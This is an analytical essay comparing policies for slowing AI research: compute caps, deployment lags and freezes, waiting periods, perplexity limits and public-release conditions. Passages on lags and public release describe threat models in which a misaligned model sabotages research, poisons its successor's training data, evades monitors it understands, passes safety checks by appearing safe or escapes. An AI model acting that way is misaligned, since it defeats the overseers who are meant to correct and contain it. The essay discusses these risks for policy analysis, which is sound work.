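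Dean and Larsen's cuts from 66% to 20% or 15% are 3.3-fold and 4.4-fold, both smaller than tenfold. If research effort responds to compute as in the illustration, the formula gives slowdowns of about 2.6-fold and 3.3-fold.

The delay from a 3.3-fold slowdown depends on how long the research would otherwise have taken. Six months of research would take about 20 months, a delay of 14 months, and two years of research would take more than six and a half years. The formula gives a one-year delay if the explosion would otherwise have been a little over five months away. If it was further off, Dean and Larsen's estimate implies a slowdown of less than 3.3, perhaps because real companies keep adding chips.

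### Doing more with the compute that remains

A company under a cap would surely try to get more out of its remaining compute. It would drop its least promising experiments first. It might also train fewer large models to leave more compute for experiments. In the growth model, by contrast, experiments, AI researchers and final training runs are all cut in the same proportion. Before the cap started, the company could generate large amounts of training data for later use, a tactic the AI Futures Project worried about in connection with a full pause.

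More fundamentally, AI researchers might become so good at choosing experiments that compute hardly limits them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a shortage of compute may not stop a software-driven intelligence explosion until its late stages. The AI Futures Model, by contrast, assumes that experiment compute is a severe bottleneck on research during this period. If Forethought is right, k and the slowdown are both smaller than in the simulations.

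The growth model gives a rough estimate of this effect. If a tenfold cut didn't reduce research effort at all (k = 1), progress would still be about 3.2 times slower with b = 1, because training a model with the new algorithms would still take chips. The slowdown would almost disappear only if b were also close to 0, meaning that software improvements hardly got harder to find and the company could use them to make up for the missing chips.

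Uncapped companies can also make better use of their compute. AI researchers who choose good experiments for a company that uses 15% of its compute for capabilities research could do the same for one that uses 66%. The second company would still progress faster, and its progress is the baseline for measuring how much the cap delays the first. So I think this objection is a good reason to expect a less than proportional slowdown, which the model already predicts, but a much weaker reason to expect no slowdown.

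### A fixed share of a growing total

A percentage cap limits only the share of compute spent on capabilities research, so the amount can still grow as AI companies buy more chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that OpenAI's compute stock grows around 2.2 times a year. At that rate, a company that cut its capabilities share from 66% to 20% would have as much capabilities compute as before within about 18 months, or in a little under two years with a 15% cap. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it.

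The cap gives companies another reason to grow. Under a 15% cap, a company that buys 100,000 chips to serve customers can use another 15,000 for capabilities research. Serving more customers also brings in money for more chips.

Even so, the capped company stays behind where it would otherwise have been. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to estimate how far behind. They study METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, while research compute also grew at a steady rate. Their model uses much the same law of software progress as the one above, but with experiment compute as the only input, and it leads to a simple rule:

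growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods stay the same and only the compute changes. Time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, flattening somewhat at the high end, and the slope was similar in both families. They don't consider this decisive, since it covers only two families.

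The rule is about the growth of compute, while the tenfold-cut model is about its level. A percentage cap lowers the level once and then lets growth continue. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon would therefore eventually grow at its old rate again, but behind its original schedule. The delay would approach the time the company needs to regain its old capabilities compute, which is a little under two years for the 15% cap if compute grows by a factor of 2.2 a year. Given how rough both figures are, that is not far from Dean and Larsen's one year.

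However, the model explicitly rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which is Dean and Larsen's main worry. If AI labour is already speeding up research without a matching increase in compute, as Amodei's account of 2026 suggests, the rule may no longer hold. The paper's forecasts also predate that acceleration. For example, it projected that a slowdown in OpenAI's compute growth would delay month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033.

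A regulator could offset growth in total compute by lowering the percentage. To hold capabilities compute constant while total compute grew 2.2 times a year, a 15% cap would have to fall to about 7% after one year and 3% after two. The regulator could instead limit the absolute amount of compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, recommends a hard cap on total research compute as the first of several restrictions. An absolute cap removes the incentive to buy chips to do more research, but it restricts the largest companies most and might not affect smaller ones at all. A percentage cap treats them alike, which may make it easier for the largest companies to accept.

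The growing stock of chips causes another problem if the cap ends, because the company could move its customer-serving compute back into research and progress would jump. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) acknowledge this "compute overhang" in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, which discusses a different limit, on how well new models may predict text. They reply that almost every way of slowing AI builds up some overhang, and that it does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. Governments might also lift the limit gradually, or never. Rivals also can't copy a stock of chips as easily as an unused algorithm.

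The potential speed of the jump is more worrying. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* discusses an international agreement under which countries would destroy the compute of any party that broke it, and warns that taking several days to detect a violation could be too slow, because an intelligence explosion might already be under way or over. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing compute disclosures every two weeks. That seems often enough to show whether a company is gradually exceeding its cap, but a company that abandoned the cap with a much larger stock of chips could make a lot of progress before the next disclosure.

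## Requiring older or weaker models for AI research

Under a compute cap, researchers can use their company's best model for whatever work the remaining chips allow. A deployment lag or freeze lets the company use all its chips but requires its researchers to work with an older or weaker model.

Lifland and Dean define an X-month lag in two ways. In the simpler version, a company may use a model for AI research only once the model is X months old. In the other, the company may use a model of any age, as long as it is no more capable than the models the company trained X months ago. Under a freeze, regulators pick a capability level, and no company may use a model above it for AI research. That level stays fixed until somebody changes it, whereas the limit under a lag rises as the company trains better models.

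Lifland and Dean also distinguish internal-only rules, which restrict the company's own use, from uniform rules, which also delay public release. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, starting with model A in January, and that models A to F score 100, 110, 125, 145, 170 and 200 on a test of general capability.

| | July | October | January | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model | C (125) | D (145) | E (170) | F (200) |
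| Best model for research, six-month lag | A (100) | B (110) | C (125) | D (145) |
| Best model for research, freeze at 120 | B (110) | B (110) | B (110) | B (110) |
| Best model for customers, internal-only lag or freeze | C | D | E | F |
| Best model for customers, uniform six-month lag | A | B | C | D |

(The example assumes the company stays on schedule, although a rule that worked would delay the later models.) Under the lag, the researchers are 25 points behind the newest model in July and 55 points behind by the following April. The freeze is milder in July, leaving them 15 points behind, but much stricter by April, leaving them 90 points behind.

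Suppose the company also trains a small, cheap model in October that scores 105. If the lag goes by age, researchers can't use it until April. If the lag goes by capability, they can use it at once, because it is weaker than B, which is already six months old. Allowing this seems sensible, although the company could run more copies of a cheaper model at the same time. An age limit is easier to audit, because the auditor mostly needs a date. A capability limit requires somebody to measure capability reliably, and the company would gain by making the small model look weak.

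An internal-only lag produces a negative internal-public gap, meaning that customers have newer models than the company's researchers. In July, for example, customers have C while researchers use A. The AI Futures Project said in August that this was an advantage because it helps society respond to new models. A uniform lag gives customers and researchers the same model, but the company loses six months of sales on each new one. A uniform freeze would be much harsher, since customers would never get anything better than B.

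Regulators could also do the opposite, delaying public release while researchers keep using the new model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Project's second blog, warns against this unless development and internal deployment are delayed too. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months.

### From nine months to fourteen days

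The AI Futures Project proposed the longest lag that anyone in the debate has specified. Its August proposal would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist with AI research. The project called nine months its best guess and mentioned a ban on any use of AI in AI research as the extreme version. It also mentioned the freeze in a footnote, adding that a freeze within one country would be feasible only at a fairly high capability level.

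The project liked the nine-month rule partly because it would delay the point at which AIs could sabotage research, or align the next model to themselves instead of to people. It also thought people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule. If they are right that AI speeds up research only a little, using a nine-month-old model would barely slow a company's research.

To enforce the rule, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The project thought they could learn to do this with some practice. Ideally they would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research. If companies abused the exemptions, regulators could drop them, or allow safety research only on compute set aside for work that the company publishes. Lifland points out that auditors would also need to know what the company's other chips were being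 used for, since researchers could otherwise run a forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

Wang's rule would make developers wait before using a new checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. The wait would begin when the developer files a hash of the checkpoint, a short fingerprint that would change if the weights changed, with an auditor. It would initially last 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, since problems in more capable models take longer to find.

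Suppose X is 10, and a developer files one checkpoint on 1 March and a better one on 8 March. Staff can use the first from 11 March and the second from 18 March. If the developer files often enough, staff are always about ten days behind the training run. Under the nine-month rule, by contrast, the count starts only when training ends.

Training continues during the wait because Wang doesn't count further training of a checkpoint's own weights as internal use. She didn't want to give developers a reason to file fewer checkpoints.

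The wait applies to a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Because Wang's rule uses that model as the baseline, small improvements add up until they trigger a wait. If the rule compared each model only with the one just before it, a company could avoid waiting by making many small improvements. Developers would first judge for themselves whether a family is covered, and would be penalized if they wrongly said it wasn't. Models below a fixed capability floor would be exempt.

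Wang also allows for emergencies. If a model is doing harm and its developer has a newly trained, repaired version that could stop it, the auditor can release that one checkpoint early, only for use against that incident. The body that sets the standards then confirms or revokes the decision within a set number of days.

Amodei wants a law with a similar waiting period. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. During that time, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. Amodei regards recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, and the waiting period is his way of setting a limit partway along it. At one end are mundane jobs like writing code to filter data, which Anthropic has used models for over several years. At the other end, a model would build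 its successor, which would build the next, without people intervening or understanding the process. Amodei calls this "full" self-improvement. He thinks AI may soon be capable of it and that no company should do it.

Amodei's wait is longer than Wang's starting point, but it restricts use of the new model for only one purpose. During the wait, a company could still sell the model, and staff could test it or use it for accounting. They could presumably also use it for safety research, so someone would have to decide how to treat safety research that also improves capabilities, as under a compute cap. The law would also have to specify the baseline that a model's capabilities must significantly exceed. Wang's baseline, the last model to complete its wait, would work here too.

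Anthropic is trying a version of this on itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). As with the proposed law, the wait doesn't apply to other uses of the model. In the same essay, Anthropic separately announced a pause on general release of new advanced models while safety and security measures catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Under both measures, Anthropic's researchers could be using a model after two weeks while the public has no access to it, which is why Patel wants public release to be a condition too.

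### Why delaying one training run does so little

Anthropic's six-week delay moved the start of pretraining from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch. The company's 14-day wait, by contrast, begins only once a model exists.

Lifland thinks a 14-day wait would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over that research. His median estimate for the effect of the six-week pretraining delay was only two to three days. He says the effect is small because research continues while pretraining is paused.

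As an invented example, suppose Anthropic's software gets twice as efficient every six months, and the postponed run would have taken 20 weeks. After six more weeks of research, the same training needs about 15% less computation, so the run takes 17 weeks and finishes three weeks late instead of six. Meanwhile, researchers can keep improving and using their existing models, and can run experiments on any chips the postponed run would have occupied. Dangerous capabilities can therefore be delayed by much less than the run is. The pretraining delay also happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to every new model.

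The six weeks may be worth having if Anthropic uses them to improve its security, but they do very little to slow AI down.

### How much a lag slows research

A toy model is enough to show how a lag works. Let A(t) be the capability of a company's best model at time t, measured by how much research it can do, and suppose AI does all the research. If researchers can use the best model, capability grows in proportion to itself:

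A′(t) = k × A(t)

With a lag of X, today's progress depends on the model from X ago:

A′(t) = k × A(t − X)

To find the long-run growth rate, suppose that A grows exponentially at a rate g, so that A(t) = e^(gt). Substituting this into the equation and dividing both sides by e^(gt) gives

g = k × e^(−gX)

If k = 2 per year and X = 3 months (0.25 years), then g is about 1.4, since 2 × e^(−0.35) ≈ 1.4. Capability grows about 4-fold in a year with the lag, compared with about 7.4-fold without it. The model that researchers may use has e^(−gX), or about 70%, of the best model's capability, and research runs at about 70% of its old speed.

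The same three months matter more when progress is faster.

| Growth rate without a lag (k) | Growth rate with a three-month lag | Usable model as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 82% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 2.3 | 57% |
| 8 | 3.4 | 43% |

Requiring researchers to use a three-month-old model hardly slows them when AI is improving slowly, but slows them a lot when it is improving quickly, because the old model is then far behind the newest one. The AI Futures Project's simulations showed the same pattern. Compared with the project's minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, the nine-month rule allowed faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. This is a strong argument for lags if time is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion.

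In the toy model, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress. If each doubling instead multiplied the speed by a fixed factor above two, then without a lag, capability would become infinite at a finite date. This is a highly simplified mathematical version of an intelligence explosion. Any lag prevents it, because progress over the next X months then depends entirely on models that already exist. That progress is always finite, though it may still be enormous. Amodei describes his waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", and the comparison with a nuclear reactor is fair in this respect.

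A freeze changes the equation more drastically. If F is the capability of the best model that researchers may use, then

A′(t) = k × F

and capability grows by the same amount each year instead of by the same percentage. Start with a best model exactly at the frozen level, and keep k at 2. The best model becomes ten times as capable after about 14 months with no rule, 20 months with a three-month lag and four and a half years with a freeze. To become a hundred times as capable, it needs 2.3 years, 3.3 years and about 50 years. The freeze breaks the loop, because better models no longer produce faster research. It also removes the danger that a model above the limit will sabotage the research, as long as the company obeys the rule and has measured its models correctly.

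The toy model leaves out a great deal. People still do some of the research, and a lag doesn't slow them down, so its effect today is smaller than these figures suggest. The model doesn't include chips, and in it, improvements never get harder to find. Real models arrive in steps, so a lag of a few weeks doesn't slow researchers in months when they have no new model to wait for. Companies would also learn to get more out of an old model, such as by giving it better tools or running more copies. That matters most for a freeze, because over 50 years (or even five) they would surely find many ways to do this.

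Gould and Bostock (2026) forecast the effects of Amodei's proposal in more detail in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short, they explain, because researchers keep working with the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one. The delays are still longer than the waits because each late model makes the next one later.

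If k = 2 and the research would otherwise have taken 15 months, the toy model gives delays of about 132 and 34 days, similar to the forecasts. Both inputs are made up, so this shows only that the forecasts are about what one would expect from a simple feedback loop.

Lifland's own estimates are for two earlier milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, the delays would be two weeks and four weeks. These are medians of wide distributions, and for the 60-to-90-day estimate he generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models, so the real delay could well be shorter.

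In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not produce a delay that long. With the toy model's inputs, a lag of a little over six months produces a year's delay, and the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag would produce about 16 months. The qualified agency could reach a delay of a year or more by lengthening the waiting period, if it was willing to use its discretion. Lifland calls the proposal a good first step but wants a longer period, and he sees some value in the 14-day experiment as practice. He and Dean rate lags about as highly as compute caps or slightly lower, and would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows a company immediately.

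### A limit on what companies may train

Under a freeze, a company can keep training and selling better models as long as it doesn't use them for AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting the training itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), he argued that AI companies should compare their progress and agree on limits using a measure called perplexity.

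Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI tested its models on code it had kept out of their training.

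Pachocki believes that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction, and he expects more of them when log-perplexity reaches around 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes that developers commit to not crossing a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The milestone might be a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

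The perplexity limit stops companies from training models beyond it, so nobody can steal or misuse those models. The freeze doesn't offer this protection. But a company at the perplexity limit could still use its best model for AI research, at full speed and with all its chips.

Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version, in which companies train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. One of their main objections is that this restricts only pretraining, which they see as a reason to add other limits. They find it plausible that a company could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. That researcher could then most likely build smarter AIs without breaking the limit.

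OpenAI's data make this objection look strong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, so a limit slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed almost all of it. Pretraining has improved a lot since GPT-5.3, so the limit is more relevant now. The perplexity data are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

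Differences in how companies split text into tokens also make their models hard to compare. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total score of 1.4 on the logarithmic scale. A model that reads the word as one token scores 1.4 per token, while a model that reads it as two averages 0.7. A limit on the per-token average would therefore restrict Anthropic first. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of this problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of test texts.

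They worry more about deliberate gaming. A company could train a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite and it passes any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one. Some cases would be unclear even to an honest auditor, such as a company starting to train its models to predict several tokens at once.

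Another objection is that researchers would keep discovering better algorithms that the company wasn't allowed to use for a better model. Thieves could steal these algorithms, or the company could use them all at once when the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm, and would favour it much more if it also restricted work on new pretraining algorithms. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own curve. He considers the measure an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

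Lags also create an overhang, as Larsen and colleagues acknowledge. A company under a nine-month lag already has the newer models that its researchers aren't allowed to use. If the rule ended, the company could speed up its research by letting them switch to the newest model the same day, without buying chips or training anything.

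## Using only publicly released models for AI research

On 24 November, the day Lifland and Dean published their comparison, Brinton suggested that AI companies should use only publicly released models for their internal research. Whether researchers may use a model would then depend on whether the public can use it too, whereas under a lag or a freeze it depends on the model's age or capability. A company would presumably still be free to test an unreleased model, since it could hardly release one responsibly without testing it.

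Brinton mainly wants people outside the companies to see what is going on. If there is an intelligence explosion, he hopes they can at least witness it, which is hard if the models doing the work are never released. Under his rule, users, journalists and outside researchers would get every model used for AI research no later than the company's own researchers did.

He also thinks secret models intensify the race between companies. Some evidence for this comes from OpenAI. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on its coding agent Codex, wrote in September that the Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it wasn't generally available. He added that OpenAI had moved some of its plans forward by six months because of Astra, as Liberty (2026) reports in *Living One Model Ahead*. Sottiaux isn't neutral about his own company's model, but a competitor who believes him has to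 assume that OpenAI is further ahead than its products suggest, and so has a reason to hurry.

The rule would cost companies little revenue, because they could sell each new model as soon as it was ready, and Brinton thinks it would also let the United States keep its lead over China. He concedes that it wouldn't be enough on its own to pace AI. A company's researchers would wait only as long as the company took to release a model after training it, which could be two months or less than a day. The company chooses the length of that wait and would want a short one.

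### How far ahead Anthropic's internal models are

Brinton used a chart that METR published in November to measure the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. The chart plots the models by date and by score on a scale called the AECI. For internal models, the date is when most Anthropic employees could use them.

The AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Epoch AI designed the original index to turn many benchmark results (37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*) into one number for each model. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners also use to compare students who sat different tests. Each model has an ability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply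 the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a much more able model scores close to 100%. Fitting this equation to all known results at once gives an ability for every model. This works even for two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as enough other models were tested on both of their benchmarks.

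Anthropic took Epoch's software and added its own benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two scales are not directly comparable. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, scores 179.4 on Anthropic's scale and 173 on Epoch's, a difference bigger than the gap Brinton was trying to measure.

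His calculation runs from late February, when staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got an unreleased model labelled Model 4. For each day he compared the best internal model with the best public one, and the average gap was about 5 points. A US export control directive forced Fable 5 offline three days after its launch in June, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5*. While Fable was unavailable, the best public model was an older one. Accounting for this raises the average gap to 5.4 points, and a further adjustment lowers it to 4.5.

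Points on this scale can be converted into time using the trend on the same chart, which *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) estimates at about 29 points a year. At that rate, 5 points is about nine weeks of progress, and the range from 4.5 to 5.4 points is about eight to ten weeks. Progress at Anthropic was roughly half as fast a year earlier, so the same 5 points would then have taken about four months.

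On 4 December, Seth Lifland (2026; not Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project) pointed out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic had just mentioned an internal model with a score of 186.3, 6.9 points ahead of the best public model, Fable 5.2. He compared this gap to the jump from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, so Brinton's 5 points would be a bit less than three-quarters of that jump.

A gap of 6.9 points is about three months of progress at dprkay's rate. A commenter under the post, who assumed 2 points a month, estimated three and a half months. The gap widens whenever staff get a new model and narrows whenever the public does, so one day's figure can be far from the average and doesn't show that the gap is growing. Fable 5.2 was already a month old on the day of this comparison. dprkay notes that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points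 higher, about three weeks of progress.

All of these figures are rough. The error bars on METR's chart are very wide. The same commenter found a score of 177.1 for Mythos 5.2, Fable's less restricted counterpart, in Anthropic's documentation. The discrepancy of 2.3 points, which might be due to a different weighting of the benchmarks, is almost half of the average gap.

The averages also probably understate what people inside the company can do. A small team may get a model well before most employees, and insiders can use far more compute on each task. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), puts the difference in compute at roughly 10,000-fold. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) gives an example with a smaller gap, in which a 36-hour research run uses 31 million tokens and a subscriber who exhausts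 a $200 plan uses about 3 million in the same time. Public release would close the gap in models but leave most of the gap in compute, so Brinton's witnesses would still see less than the company does.

### Ninety days of public use

Patel published a stricter version on 2 December, under which a company could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been using the model for at least 90 days. Patel presents this as an amendment to Amodei's waiting period, which would run whether or not anybody outside the company had access.

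Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March, and that Amodei's wait lasts 90 days from then. The company's researchers could start using the model on these dates:

| Rule | Public release on 15 March | Public release on 1 May | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | 30 May | 30 May | 30 May |
| Brinton's rule | 15 March | 1 May | Never |
| Patel's rule | 13 June | 30 July | Never |

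Patel's rule works like a deployment lag of at least 90 days, plus the time the company takes to prepare the release. Unlike Brinton's rule, it slows a company down even if it releases every model immediately.

Patel doesn't want companies to release every model. Before releasing one, they should take the time to make it honest and to build safeguards against its use for bioweapons or cyberattacks. But the rule doesn't reward them for taking that time. In the example, a company that cuts its preparation from two months to two weeks gets its research model 47 days sooner. A regulator would therefore need to set a minimum standard for releases, or the rule would push companies to skimp on these safeguards.

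He expects the 90 days to let developers learn from problems that arise in public use and fix them before the model shapes its successor. The public and governments would notice how capable AI had become. The leading company would find it harder to gather extreme power in secret, or to frighten its competitors into racing.

Patel thinks the gap between internal and public models will grow without a rule, because the same release delay matters more when progress is faster. He suspects the delay will also get longer, because releasing a model takes a lot of tedious work. The company has to build classifiers and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, deal with lawyers and the press, and train the model for tasks like making slide decks that are no use in AI research. All this slows the company's own research. If new models start to replace office workers, each release might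 also provoke a political reaction that secret research would not.

At the same time, serving customers becomes less worthwhile if a company believes it will earn far more by reaching superintelligence first. Patel, quoted in AdamYedidia's *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026), cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. The firm estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. It also estimates that training, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude take more than 70% of the company's compute. These figures don't come from Anthropic, but they fit Stix and colleagues' 2025 prediction that companies would put their own research first.

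### Is a model unfit for the public also unfit for research?

Brinton put the central argument in his title, and Patel develops it. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a company's safeguards are too weak to let the public use a model safely, the model is unfit for the public.
2. Building a successor demands at least as much trust in a model as public use does.
3. So a model that is unfit for the public is unfit for AI research.

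Almost everyone would accept the first premise. Patel supports the second by saying that recursive self-improvement is by far the most dangerous thing anyone will do with these models. He compares a company that doesn't release a model but uses it for AI research to a pit bull owner who thinks the dog is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby.

Higher stakes don't quite establish the second premise, though, because the conclusion follows only if everything that makes a model unfit for the public also makes it unfit for research. Suppose a model is well aligned, in that it never pursues goals of its own and does careful, honest work for its users, but a clever prompt can get it to explain how to make a biological weapon. In Patel's terms, it is a dog that bites only when strangers tease it. If one person in a million would try such a prompt, a billion users would include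 a thousand such people, while a staff of 5,000 would most likely include none. (The figures are invented, and vetting should make the staff safer still.) This model is clearly unfit for the public but might be acceptable for research.

Patel replies that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor. If the company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, he says, they can't be trusted to catch a group of rogue agents poisoning the training data for future models or leaving vulnerabilities in the systems meant to contain those models. He adds that the successor will be able to do everything people fear from the current model, and more.

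This is a good argument about monitors. Catching a model misbehaving is a similar task in public and internal deployment, and it seems harder internally because a model that wants to sabotage research may know a lot about how the company monitors it. A company that admits its monitoring doesn't work in public deployment should have to explain why it trusts that monitoring internally.

The argument is weaker when applied to everything else a release requires. Much of what makes serving the public difficult is that there are so many strangers, and nearly all of them must be able to work undisturbed. Inside the company, monitors can read more and the company can accept more false alarms, staff can withhold permissions, and managers know who is typing. A filter that one determined user in ten thousand can defeat could be useless against bioweapons but still adequate for a few thousand employees.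 So the problems of public release overlap heavily with those of research use, but some arise only in public release.

Patel could respond that nobody can tell whether the model in the example is well aligned. If a clever prompt defeats its refusals, perhaps its good behaviour is shallow in general, and over months of research it will receive many strange prompts, often written by other AIs. Employees can also turn malicious, and thieves can steal the model. These are reasons to be suspicious of any company that says its model is only dangerous in the wrong hands. They make the conclusion a good presumption, but one that may have exceptions.

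Brinton's rule and Patel's would both let a company connect a model to its training systems even if the model is harmless in conversation but dangerous with that access. The model could answer customers' questions well for the 90 days before it is connected, and no customer would see anything wrong, because customers can't give it the chance to alter the data that its successor will learn from.

This shows that a model can be safe for the public but unsafe for research. That is consistent with the numbered argument, which is only about models that are unfit for the public. Public release can be one condition for research use, but somebody still has to examine how the model behaves with the permissions researchers would give it. AdamYedidia, who found most of Patel's essay very convincing, also doubts that a trouble-free public period is much evidence that a model is safe for recursive self-improvement.

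AdamYedidia also restates the argument without the subset claim. The new version is that releasing a powerful model is risky, but less risky than using it to build its successor, so a company should take the smaller risk first. That is sensible as long as the company can learn something from the release and can withdraw the model if it goes badly. The argument doesn't fully deal with the bioweapon example, where public release is the larger risk. It works best for models that may have dangerous goals of their own.

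### Which version the public gets

The rules assume that the public and the researchers use the same model, but versions of a model with the same weights can perform differently. In Patel's example, Anthropic should not use Mythos for AI research unless Fable has been released to the public. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards (paddo, 2026, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*). On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, Fable scored 5.1 points lower because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks.

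With an earlier version of Fable, a classifier passed some of the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, without telling users. paddo adds that in Anthropic's own tests of attacks on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. This is a good sign for the safeguards, but it also means that the customers who push the model hardest are often testing a different model from the one the researchers have. 90 days without incident would therefore provide correspondingly little evidence about Mythos.

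Researchers inside AI companies may use models with fewer safeguards than customers do. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say companies often have not deployed safeguards internally. If a model is safe for the public only because of a classifier, its public record doesn't show that it is safe to use without one. One remedy would be to require the same safeguards inside the company unless there is a specific reason to remove them. Another would be to give some outside researchers the less restricted version during the 90 days.

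Patel suggests it might be sensible for the public version to refuse advanced machine-learning research, so that foreign competitors can't use it to improve their own models while American companies wait. This would take away part of what Brinton wants, because the public could watch the model write essays and fix bugs but couldn't see how good it was at building AI, the ability that matters most in an intelligence explosion. It would also leave competitors without the help that the leading company will get on day 91, so they would have almost as much reason to race as before. Letting the public version do AI research would fix both problems, but it would also speed up everyone else.

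A company could also technically comply by releasing a weakened version of its model or charging a price that nobody would pay. The LessWrong post *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* makes a related proposal, that companies serve their internal models to one another, and raises both problems without resolving them. A law would need to define public release in terms of the model's weights, the restrictions on it and its price.

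### The case for keeping models inside

Much of the reasoning behind the public-release condition appeared in July, in the AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*. The essay describes a company that uses one AI to build a more capable one. Safety checks usually come just before the second AI's public release, because that is when a catastrophe would happen, but by then it may be too late. If the first AI was misaligned and did most of the research, it had ample opportunity to shape the second AI's goals. The second AI might be good enough at appearing safe to pass the checks, or might outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release. It might also escape or be stolen. Even if people noticed a problem, competition would push them to release something so useful.

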